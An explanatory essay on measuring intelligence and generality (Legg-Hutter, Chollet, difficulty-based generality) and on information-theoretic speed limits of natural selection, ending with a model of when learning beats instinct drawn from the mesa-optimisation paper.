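Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer is marked wrong on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because the weights are unequal.

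Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Real programs would be far longer. We compare a simple learning program with one that can only play chess. The last column gives the weights on a second reference machine.

| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 0.8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
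| Alternating between the buttons pays | 0.6 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, the learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275 and the chess program about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise expect Deep Blue to score very low. They note that Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

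The second machine has chess built in. The one-bit program "1" runs chess, and a "0" followed by any program for the first machine runs that program as before. Every other program is therefore one bit longer than it was on the first machine. The learner's score falls to 0.1375 and the chess program's rises to 0.5, which reverses their ranking.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that this can happen to any agent. Its main case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights environments by 2^(−K), learns from what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it gets the highest possible score if the scorer uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

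Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment with a trap. The environment behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI will then keep to the rule unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and as long as it keeps to the rule, it can't find out whether the trap is real. If the rule predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, and a random guesser will beat it. When scored using an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI bound to a bad enough rule gets close to the minimum. Conversely, for any rule that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

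Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the choice of machine can change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but we lack a principle that rules such machines out. One could require that a standard machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

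The measure has other difficulties even if everyone agrees on a machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet the few with shorter programs almost completely determine the score. On the first machine in the example above, for instance, raising the learner's reward in the first environment from 0.8 to 0.81 adds 0.0025 to its score, more than twice what it would gain from perfect chess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can calculate K in general, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges.

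### Chollet: learning instead of stored skill

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its performance. They accept that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They also leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human problem-solving ability wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Slow learners lose some reward while they learn, which an agent that already has the answers avoids.

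The AI researcher François Chollet objected to this way of scoring in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system may score highly on a task only because programmers wrote the solution in or because it practised millions of times. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. This definition counts built-in solutions and practice as resources used.

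The result resembles speed per trial, corrected for what the system started with. If one program masters a puzzle in ten attempts and another needs ten million, the first counts as the better learner only if its programmers did not supply most of the solution. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now a common test for language models, are designed to limit this problem by requiring only basic notions such as objects and counting.

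The difference between skill and learning matters most on unfamiliar problems. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual journeys, so a test of those would rank her first. Beth will do better when both have to drive somewhere new, and she could also plan a route around heavy traffic or help design the streets of another town.

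Chollet's definition still requires a choice of tasks, because one has to specify the range over which the system acquires skill. It is also hard to apply to animals. A beaver is born with much of what it needs to build a dam, and nobody knows how to measure that inheritance on the same scale as a program's training data.

### Separating generality from capability

Another approach, from 2021, arranges problems by difficulty instead of dividing them into kinds. It starts with a curve that shows what share of the problems an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The agent's capability is the area under this curve. Its generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with complete success up to some level and complete failure beyond it:

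spread = √[capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved problems − capability)]

generality = 1 / spread

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, its capability is 5 and the average difficulty of its solved problems is 2.5. The bracket is then zero, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The table compares this agent with three others on problems with difficulties from 0 to 10.

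| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

The first three agents would all get the same average score. The last agent is weak but perfectly general, like an assistant that can do every simple task and nothing else. The measure also detects specialists without a list of domains. If a test has equal numbers of geometry and algebra problems at each difficulty, an agent that solves all the geometry problems and none of the algebra problems has a curve that is flat at one half, as in the second row.

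A rescaled version of the measure runs from −1 to 1, so that tests with different scales can be compared. An agent that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it scores 1, one that succeeds equally often at every difficulty scores 0, and one that solves only the hardest problems scores −1.

Generality has been measured on a wide range of tests. When 496 people tried 23 maze puzzles, their average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them scored below zero. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). On puzzles that ask for the missing letter in a series, 48 people averaged 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were also highly capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with regular steps but failed easy ones that followed a different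 pattern.

Ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 71 they had already met. Psychologists normally use this task to find the limit of a rat's memory, which assumes that performance holds up to a certain number of smells and then collapses. But most of the rats' performance barely changed as the number of smells grew, so that number poorly predicted whether a rat would succeed. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were both more capable and more general than macaques and six artificial neural networks. Capability and generality were closely correlated in that test, but this may be because it was designed to cover only a small range of difficulty.

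Machines were sometimes more general than humans, as on one set of simple tasks with rewards. The 419 programs that classified irises by the size of their petals and sepals averaged 0.75, well above the human averages for mazes and letters, but the tests were very different.

The iris example also shows the method's weak point, the choice of a difficulty scale. One scale rated a flower as hard to classify if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. Another counted how many yes-or-no questions a decision procedure needed to identify it. The most general program on one scale was not the most general on the other. The method therefore requires us to rank problems by difficulty instead of dividing them into kinds. Ranking is often easier, since we can count the smells a rat must remember or the steps in a maze, but comparing the difficulty of a maze with that of a smell task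 is as hard as before.

### Evaluating generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that people who evaluate language models should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and a model's score on puzzles such as ARC poorly predicts whether people prefer it or how well it does practical work. Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others, and that a single inner property explains success. They think evaluation needs only the first.

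One approach defines generality as average performance over a probability distribution of tasks. An extension of results from learning theory suggests that testing on n tasks instead of one shrinks the bound on the gap between measured and true performance by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound would be about a tenth as large. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution, and someone still has to choose that distribution.

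Dhar and colleagues then argue, rightly, that an average is not enough, because one system may fail on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. They therefore use the 2021 measure, but with a different formula for spread, which adds up the squared distances of an agent's successes from the average difficulty of those successes. By that formula, the agent that solves only the easier half of the problems and the agent that solves only the harder half have the same spread, 3.2, and so the same generality. The agent that stops at difficulty 2 has a spread of 0.8, so it counts as more general than the one that stops at 5 because it can do less. The original formula avoids both results and fits their argument better.

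### Are animals already general?

If generality and capability are separate, a mouse might be as general as a human but less capable, as some participants in online discussions of AI believe. Even simple animals have to find food, stay safe and reproduce in a physical world with varied obstacles, and natural selection would presumably have removed any blind spot that was easy to fix. On this view, an insect has high generality and low intelligence, and humans stand out for their intelligence. One supporter concedes that human culture might be an exception, since it lets people accumulate knowledge over generations in a way that other animals can't.

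The opposing view is that humans differ from other animals in the range of things they can learn. The reference entry *General intelligence* notes that bees are born able to build hives and beavers with an instinct for dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans master many subjects for which they have no special instinct. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument, using the example that humans can build moon rockets even though our ancestors never had to. It treats generality as a matter of degree, citing the Go program AlphaGo, whose algorithms could also learn chess and Atari games but could not fetch milk from a shop. It also acknowledges that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

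Some sceptics deny that humans have general intelligence, because there are problems people can't solve. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post answering the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replies that this confuses generality with universality. Universality would mean competence at every possible task, while generality is the capacity to become competent in new domains. The post adds that even a superintelligence might be unable to reverse a strong cryptographic code. This limit would not make the difference between humans and chimpanzees any less remarkable.

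The disagreement is partly about whether a generalist relies on one method or many tricks. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adds that a generalist with many tricks may also have a procedure for choosing or creating the right one. The evidence from the brain is mixed. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, which suggests specialised parts. But in people born blind, the area that normally handles vision can take on other work, such as reading braille.

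Capability and generality don't have to rise together in machines either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI systems that combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and argues against placing all minds on a single line from less to more intelligent.

The 2021 measure can be used to test the claim about animals. A species that solves almost every problem below some difficulty and almost none above it is general with limited capability. One that fails many easy problems while solving hard ones is a specialist. But the result depends on how the tester ranks the problems by difficulty. A program for building a dam in a real stream would probably be much longer than one for continuing a simple series of letters. If difficulty is measured by program length, a beaver that can build the dam but can't continue the series looks like a specialist.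 On a scale based on the problems beavers usually face, the dam is easy and the series is very hard, so the same beaver may be perfectly general.

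## Natural selection: how much it achieves, and how fast

Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. If blue-eyed animals in some species survive slightly better than brown-eyed ones, and offspring inherit their parents' eye colour, blue eyes will become more common each generation. The process has no foresight. New variants arise by chance, regardless of what the population needs, and a mutation gains no advantage now from being useful ten generations later.

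The ordering is by fitness, the average number of offspring that a variant leaves in its current surroundings. The baseline is what would happen to the same population if all variants were equally fit. The population would still change, because mutations would keep appearing and genetic drift (random changes in how common each variant is in a finite population) would spread some of them to every member and eliminate others.

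### Three bits from sixteen offspring

Early estimates of the speed of selection start from the number of deaths. If two parents have 16 offspring and on average two survive to breed, which keeps the population stable, selection can remove at most seven eighths of each generation. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so the limit is log₂(16/2) = 3 bits per generation. Larger families raise this limit slowly. A pair would need about 8.6 billion offspring to reach 32 bits.

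*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies this argument to mammals and estimates a limit of roughly 1 bit per generation. Many mammals have more than four young, but selection is far from perfect at removing the less fit ones. The whole gene pool shares that one bit, so mutations compete for a limited number of deaths. If one mutation gives its bearers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more, an animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second.

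Yudkowsky then moved from speed to size. Copying errors damage genes in every generation, so a population can keep a gene working only if selection removes damaged copies as fast as they appear. A mutation that always kills disappears after one death, while one that kills one bearer in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 bearers before it causes a death. This rule, which geneticists call "one mutation, one death", implies that a trivial gene takes as much selection to maintain as a vital one.

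Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10^8 per generation. With about one bit of selection to spend, Yudkowsky concluded, a mammal species can protect about 10^8 bases. There are four kinds of base, so each holds 2 bits:

10^8 bases × 2 bits = 2 × 10^8 bits = 25 megabytes

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so by this argument some 97% of it must be meaningless.

### Two senses of "bit", and a failed simulation

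The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had confused two senses of "bit". A bit of selection is the ability to eliminate half the possibilities, while a bit of DNA is a unit of storage. Aaronson imagined a program in which most of the code arises at random or follows mechanically from earlier code, and a programmer gets only K chances to set a bit. The programmer makes only K bits' worth of choices, but far more than K bits of the finished program may do something useful, because the chosen bits and the random ones work together.

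Yudkowsky accepted this point about speed. When a copying accident duplicates a gene and the copy takes on a new function, many useful bases appear together, so the speed limit doesn't restrict how many bases can change. But he defended the ceiling, because copying errors damage the new bases like any others. Aaronson agreed that this was a better argument than the one he had attacked. He suggested that a genome might still protect any amount of information if it had an error-correcting code, in which some genes could make up for damage to others, but he thought it unlikely that real organisms have such a code.

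The ceiling failed for another reason. Yudkowsky tested it with a short program in which random pairs of parents had four offspring each and the fitter half of all the offspring survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1 per bit, he expected the population to maintain 10 good bits, but it maintained 20. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the rate therefore quadrupled the information, whereas Yudkowsky's argument predicted it would only double.

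A later commenter changed the program so that each offspring had a single parent. The population then maintained 6 bits at a mutation rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 bits at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. The number of bits roughly doubled each time the mutation rate halved, as Yudkowsky had predicted, but the totals were about 0.6 of those he predicted. His rule had failed in the original program because the population reproduced sexually.

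The reason is that one death can remove many mutations. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*. Suppose the animals in a population carry an average of 10,000 harmful mutations each. Sex shuffles the mutations among the offspring, so some get more than others, with a typical spread of about √10,000 = 100. If the half of the offspring with the most mutations die, the average falls by roughly 100 in one generation. The population can therefore tolerate about 100 new mutations per animal per generation.

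A genome with G meaningful bases and a mutation rate of m receives m × G new mutations per generation, and selection can remove about √G of them. Selection can keep up with mutation as long as G is less than about 1/m². For m = 10^-8, this limit is 10^16 bases, over three million times as many as the human genome contains.

Yudkowsky added a warning to his post and withdrew the calculation. He still believed there was some speed limit, since nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and he noted that a failed argument for 25 megabytes doesn't show that the true figure is higher. The square-root argument also assumes that the least fit half always dies, which favours a higher estimate of selection's speed.

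Wei Dai described a puzzle that helps explain how one bit of selection can remove so many mutations. Alice has to answer 100 true-or-false questions and knows nothing about the subject. Bob has seen the answers but can send her only one bit. If he tells her the answer to one question, she can expect to get 50.5 right. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time, she can expect about 54. The second message adds about four correct answers to the 50 she could expect from guessing, but it raises the strength of her result by only about one bit, because it only puts her in the better half of the possible scores. Similarly, selection can add several good bases to a genome while raising the strength of the result by only about one bit.

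### Kimura, Worden and MacKay

Speed limits on evolution were proposed before Yudkowsky's post. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura gave two arguments that a population that doubles each generation before selection can gain at most one bit per generation. In 1995 Robert Worden published a similar limit of log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per pair, and argued that it holds with or without sex. He measured information by how narrowly a species' observable traits are distributed. A species gains one bit if it goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue, or if its members' weights go from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg.

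In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the earlier paper, Worden (2022) gives an example in which evolution is much slower than the limit. Suppose a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance that one animal has all 40 bits by luck is about one in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each add 2% to fitness. A 4-bit improvement starts in about one animal in 16, and with a 2% advantage it takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so evolution adds about 0.03 bits of design per generation.

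Worden also applies his limit to brains. Animals with brains have existed for perhaps 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design can contain at most about 10 million bits. The human brain has been expanding quickly for only 2 million years, less than 1% of the time that brains have existed. From this he concludes that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates, though this depends on his limit being right.

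The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation and the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. If parents also recombine their genes, it can gain around √G bits. For the 10^8 bits that Worden takes as the size of the human genome, this is about 10,000 bits per generation. According to a comment under *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less*, MacKay's later textbook says that the largest genome a population can maintain at a mutation rate of m is around 1/m bits without recombination and 1/m² with it.

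MacKay counts good bits, so part of his disagreement with Worden resembles the difference between Alice's four extra answers and Bob's one-bit message. But they still disagree if we calculate strength instead. On MacKay's assumptions, the average genome improves each generation by roughly 0.6 of the standard deviation among random genomes. The first generation gains only about one bit of strength, but later generations gain more, because each further improvement of the same size is harder to reach by chance. Recombination keeps restoring the variation that selection uses up, so the improvement continues. After 100 generations the average genome is about 60 standard deviations better than the average random one, and a random genome would be that good less than once in 2^2,500 tries. That is an average of over 25 bits per generation, while Worden's limit for the same number of deaths is 1 bit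 per generation.

Worden's main objection is that the effects of genes don't simply add up. How well a protein works depends on how its whole chain of amino acids folds. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes to work, and an eye with one essential part missing may be useless. Worden therefore thinks fitness is at least a product of many contributions, not a sum.

MacKay's model is little affected if the effects of genes on fitness multiply rather than add. Survival in the model depends only on how individuals rank, and a product ranks them in the same order as a sum of logarithms. Mutations that help in one genetic background and harm in another are a bigger problem. According to *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011), a sexual population then responds only to the additive part of the variation in fitness, at least when selection is weak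 and recombination is fast. The additive part is what survives when each generation reshuffles its genes, and its size varies between populations. MacKay is therefore too optimistic in treating all the variation as additive, but Worden goes too far in calling the model irrelevant to any living species.

### A bound that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with and without selection. Drift and mutation make each run different, so each condition produces a probability distribution of outcomes. The information selection has accumulated is the KL divergence between the distribution with selection and the one without. If selection always fixes the same bases at n sites in the genome and leaves the rest to chance, the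 information is 2n bits.

This definition applies to a population's mix of genotypes, to the genotype of one random member, or to a trait such as height. The information in the trait can't exceed the information in the genotype, which can't exceed the information in the population. A limit on the information in the population therefore also applies to observable traits, which Worden thinks are what matter.

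The next ingredient is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally a population reproduces:

C = Σ x × w × log₂ w

The sum runs over all genotypes in the population, x is the share of the population with a given genotype, and w is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If everyone is equally fit, every w is 1 and the cost is zero. If half the population is 10% fitter than average and the other half 10% less fit, the cost is about 0.007 bits. If one eighth of the population does all the breeding, w is 8 for that eighth and 0 for the rest, so the cost is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This matches the example of sixteen offspring, so the older speed limit in effect means that a population can't gain more information than the cost of selection.

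Hledík and colleagues instead prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × average C

where N is now the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects the choice of both parents. In a sexual population of 1,000, a cost of 3 bits therefore allows up to 6,000 bits per generation.

kN is the number of times a parent is chosen to produce the next generation. Selection biases each of these choices, and C measures the bias in one of them. Wei Dai made a related point in 2007, when he noted that half of a population can be eliminated in a vast number of ways. For a population of 100, specifying which 50 die takes about 96 bits. Yudkowsky replied that most of this information would not end up in the gene pool. The later work supports both, because a population can get close to the higher limit, but only under weak selection.

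### Why weak selection is more efficient

Take a population of N asexual individuals in which one has a new beneficial mutation. In the end, the mutation either spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation, or disappears. Without selection, its chance of fixation is 1/N. If selection raises the chance to f, the information gained is

D = f × log₂(N × f) + (1 − f) × log₂[N × (1 − f) / (N − 1)]

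With N = 100 and f = 1/2, the first term is 0.5 × log₂ 50 = 2.82 bits and the second is 0.5 × log₂(50/99) = −0.49 bits. The total is about 2.3 bits. Other values of f give:

| Chance of fixation with selection | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 1/100 (no selection) | 0 bits |
| 1/50 | 0.006 bits |
| 1/10 | 0.21 bits |
| 1/2 | 2.33 bits |
| Certain | 6.64 bits |

Fixation is certain only if the mutant alone reproduces. The mutant is one hundredth of the population and has 100 times the average fitness, so the cost is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The population gains 6.64 bits, exactly one per unit of cost, although the bound would have allowed 664. Selection determines all 100 choices of parent, but together these settle only whether the mutation spreads. Selection also makes the mutation spread in one generation, which would almost never happen under drift, but the path it takes adds nothing to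 the information that remains at the end.

Weak selection wastes much less. The mutation rises and falls almost as it would by drift, with the odds slightly in its favour, and almost all the cost goes into changing how the process ends. In the limit of very weak selection, the population gains up to N bits per unit of cost, or 100 bits in this example. Each such mutation contributes very little (second row of the table), so a large total requires many of them. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden arrived at stricter limits because both used deterministic models, which leave out drift.

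Their bound allows a sexual population with an effective size of 10,000 and an average cost of 0.03 bits to gain 600 bits per generation. In a million generations it would gain 6 × 10^8 bits, or 10% of the human genome and three times Yudkowsky's ceiling. If information could not exceed cost, the same population would gain only 30,000 bits over the same period. They doubt that our ancestors gained close to the larger amount, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some earlier gains. Nobody has measured how close real populations come to this upper bound.

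### Gaining information and keeping it

Even after a population stops gaining information, selection must continue to preserve good genes, because mutation keeps damaging them. The bound above limits how fast information can increase, but Hledík and colleagues have no general bound on how much information a population can maintain, and calculate that amount only for particular cases.

The simplest case is a single site with one good and one bad variant, where each copy mutates with probability μ per generation. Strong selection eliminates each new bad copy immediately ("one mutation, one death" again), which keeps nearly every copy good and is worth about 1 bit. It maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost. Weak selection lets bad copies drift and makes good ones only somewhat more common, but it maintains up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits per unit of cost. For N = 100 and μ = 1/10,000, strong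 selection maintains about 6,900 bits per unit of cost and weak selection up to about 960,000.

A weakly selected site holds only a small fraction of a bit, so Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 such sites. Offspring inherited each site at random from one of two parents, and each good variant raised fitness by 1%. The first genomes were random, with about 500 good variants each. Good variants became more common until mutation and drift balanced selection, and the simulation then ran for another 200,000 generations.

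At that balance, the population maintained 88 bits of information about the number of good variants, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Each site held about 0.088 bits, meaning it had the good variant roughly two thirds of the time. Even so, a random genome would have as many good variants as the average member of the population less than once in 2^88 tries. The efficiency was about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the theoretical 74,000 for weak selection at independent sites.

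The simulated fitness contributions multiply and never change sign, so the result doesn't address Worden's objection about genes that only work in combination. In a larger simulation with 10,000 sites, populations without recombination maintained less information at every level of cost. Even with recombination, strong selection was less efficient than the theory for independent sites predicts, because good variants sometimes disappeared along with bad ones in the same genome.

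### How much has selection achieved?

The amount of information selection has actually put into an organism has to be estimated separately from these limits. A common method is to count the DNA bases where a change would reduce fitness and assign 2 bits to each. At least 7% of the human genome seems to consist of such bases, which gives about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of some 80 books.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show how badly this counting method can fail when genes interact. They consider a genome of 5 million bases in which changing any base alters the effect of changing every other. Starting from a random genome, evolution takes only about 17 beneficial mutations to reach one that any single change would make worse. The method therefore gives 10 million bits, even though almost all of the sequence is unchanged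 from its random start.

Peck and Waxman propose log₂(Ω/Q) instead, where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and Q is the number at least as fit as the one observed. This equals the strength measure when every type is equally likely. They derive it from description length, much as Wentworth did for utility. If a code gives the shortest labels to the fittest types, the formula is within 4 bits of the average reduction in description length for the observed type. By this measure, a cactus provides about as much information about its dry surroundings as they provide about the cactus.

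For the genome of 5 million bases, the result is only about 24 bits. The final genome is fitter than its 15 million neighbours (three alternatives at each base), but in this extreme case the neighbours' fitnesses are like independent random draws, so roughly one random genome in 15 million would be as fit. If the genes did not interact, selection would eventually find the best possible genome, and the strength would be the full 10 million bits.

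Real organisms are somewhere between these extremes. The counting method can also give too low a figure, as Hledík and colleagues note, because regions with no detectable selection may together hold a lot of weakly maintained information. Peck and Waxman expect a typical organism to score thousands of bits or more. Calculating an exact figure would require knowing how many possible organisms are at least as fit, which they suggest may be easier to work out from observable traits than from DNA.

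### Broad, but only through small steps

Selection can work on any inherited trait that affects reproduction. It has produced drought-resistant cacti, trilobite eyes with thousands of receptors, and the beaver's instinct for building dams, although the process involves no knowledge of water storage, optics or engineering. It can also make progress on problems that a species has never faced. If a new disease strikes and some members of a population happen to inherit resistance, their descendants will spread. If no member can survive, the species dies out.

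Natural selection can achieve this breadth only if each step is small enough to arise by chance and good enough to survive. Worden's 40-bit sense organ can evolve only if the partial versions are useful. A population has no way to preserve a useless part for later, whereas an engineer can spend years on a machine that does nothing until the last part is in place. Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only three known times in 3.85 billion years.

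How well small steps work depends on the fitness landscape, the pattern of fitness across all possible genotypes. In Peck and Waxman's extreme case, selection does no better than picking the best of 15 million random genomes, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem in a landscape without structure. Where similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness, selection can do much better. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) describes another obstacle, which is that in some landscapes even a local peak would take an infeasible amount of time to reach. Selection could keep improving a population there without ever reaching a peak.

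Selection is also slow to respond, because it acts only through births and deaths. An animal that meets an unfamiliar problem has to rely on the traits its species has already evolved, which often include some ability to learn.

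## Why varied surroundings favour learning over instinct

Natural selection can give an animal ready-made responses, or a nervous system that works out responses during its life. Instincts are available from birth, but selection has to find each one separately. Although a learner starts out ignorant, the same ability to learn may help it in many different places.

### Dividing bits between instinct and learning

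*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple model of the choice between learning and instinct. The paper is about machine learning and uses evolution as an analogy. A slow outer process, called the base optimiser, selects a system. If that system itself searches for good actions, it is called a mesa-optimiser. An animal that learns or plans is an example. Here, "learner" refers both to such animals and to mesa-optimisers in general.

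Suppose the outer process can supply P bits in total, and there are N kinds of environment that each require completely different behaviour. If all the bits go into instinct, each environment gets P/N of them, because instincts for a desert are useless in a swamp. Alternatively, the outer process can use f(x) bits to produce a learner that gains x bits in whichever environment it meets. The strength of the animal's behaviour in each environment is then

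(P − f(x)) / N + x

The learner applies all its effort to the environment it is in, so the last term isn't divided by N. The best learner has the x that maximises the total.

The table uses invented values, P = 100 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of environment (N) | Best x | Bits of instinct per environment | Total with learner | Instinct alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.75 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
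| 16 | 8 | 2.25 | 10.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Raising x slightly uses about 2x bits for each bit the learner gains. This takes 2x/N bits of instinct away from each environment, so improving the learner raises the total until 2x = N. With four environments, the best learner raises the total from the 25 bits that instinct would provide alone to 26. With sixteen, it raises the total from 6.25 bits to 10.25, of which the learner provides 8. From N = 20 onwards, the learner takes up all 100 bits, and adding more environments doesn't change the total.

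Up to that point, variety lowers the total in both columns, but it lowers the total for instinct more than the total for learning. It therefore favours learning without making animals better at dealing with any one environment. Hubinger and colleagues use the model to explain why plants, which rely on fixed responses, behave much more simply than animals with nervous systems.

Learning might also appear in surroundings that don't vary, if the outer process favours short descriptions. A general procedure for getting through mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through a long maze, so such a process may produce the general procedure from a single maze. Evolution somewhat favours short descriptions, because DNA specifies the structure of a brain only indirectly.

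### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that f doesn't depend on N, so a learner for sixteen environments is no harder to build than one for four. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere, though they accept that the difficulty will depend somewhat on the environment.

If the cost instead rises in proportion to N, and is still x² when N = 4, the best learner gains 2 bits and improves the total by 1 bit, whether there are four environments or sixteen. If the cost rises with the square of N, the improvement shrinks from 1 bit at N = 4 to a quarter of a bit at N = 16, so variety makes learning less worthwhile. The no-free-lunch theorem gives a reason to take rising costs seriously, since a learner can gain bits only by using some regularity in its surroundings. The model is therefore most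 plausible for environments that differ in their details but share regularities that one learner can use.

The environments must also need completely different instincts. If sixteen environments fall into four groups, and the same instincts work throughout each group, N is really 4. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague for this reason. The formula also maximises performance in the environment where the animals do worst, but if animals spend nearly all their lives in one of the sixteen, selection will mostly improve their instincts for that one.

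A smooth function such as x² also implies that a very poor learner takes very few bits to produce. A real learner may need many working parts before it is any use. If those parts take 32 bits before the learner gains anything, learning lowers the total optimisation power by at least 7 bits at N = 4 and doesn't raise it until N reaches 12. Even then, selection may be unable to produce the learner, because it can't preserve useless parts for later. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. The formula identifies the best learner but doesn't show that a series of small improvements leads to it.

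### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Once some ability to learn has evolved, it can help natural selection produce other traits. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning could guide evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan tested the idea with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

Each simulated organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene of type 1 makes the connection, type 0 leaves it out, and type "?" makes it a switch that the organism can set during its life. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks is useful, so finding it is a 20-bit result. A network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

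The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and stops if it finds the good network. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 + 19 × (guesses left) / 1,000

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, one that succeeds halfway through has 10.5, and one born with the right network has 20. Offspring inherit some genes from each parent but none of the switch settings.

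An organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks has only 1,024 combinations to try, so it has about a 62% chance of success. Its genes supply 10 of the 20 bits it needs, and guessing supplies the rest. About three of the original 1,000 organisms have no 0 genes, and there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them will succeed in the first generation. In a population without question marks, the chance that at least one organism has the right network is about one in a thousand.

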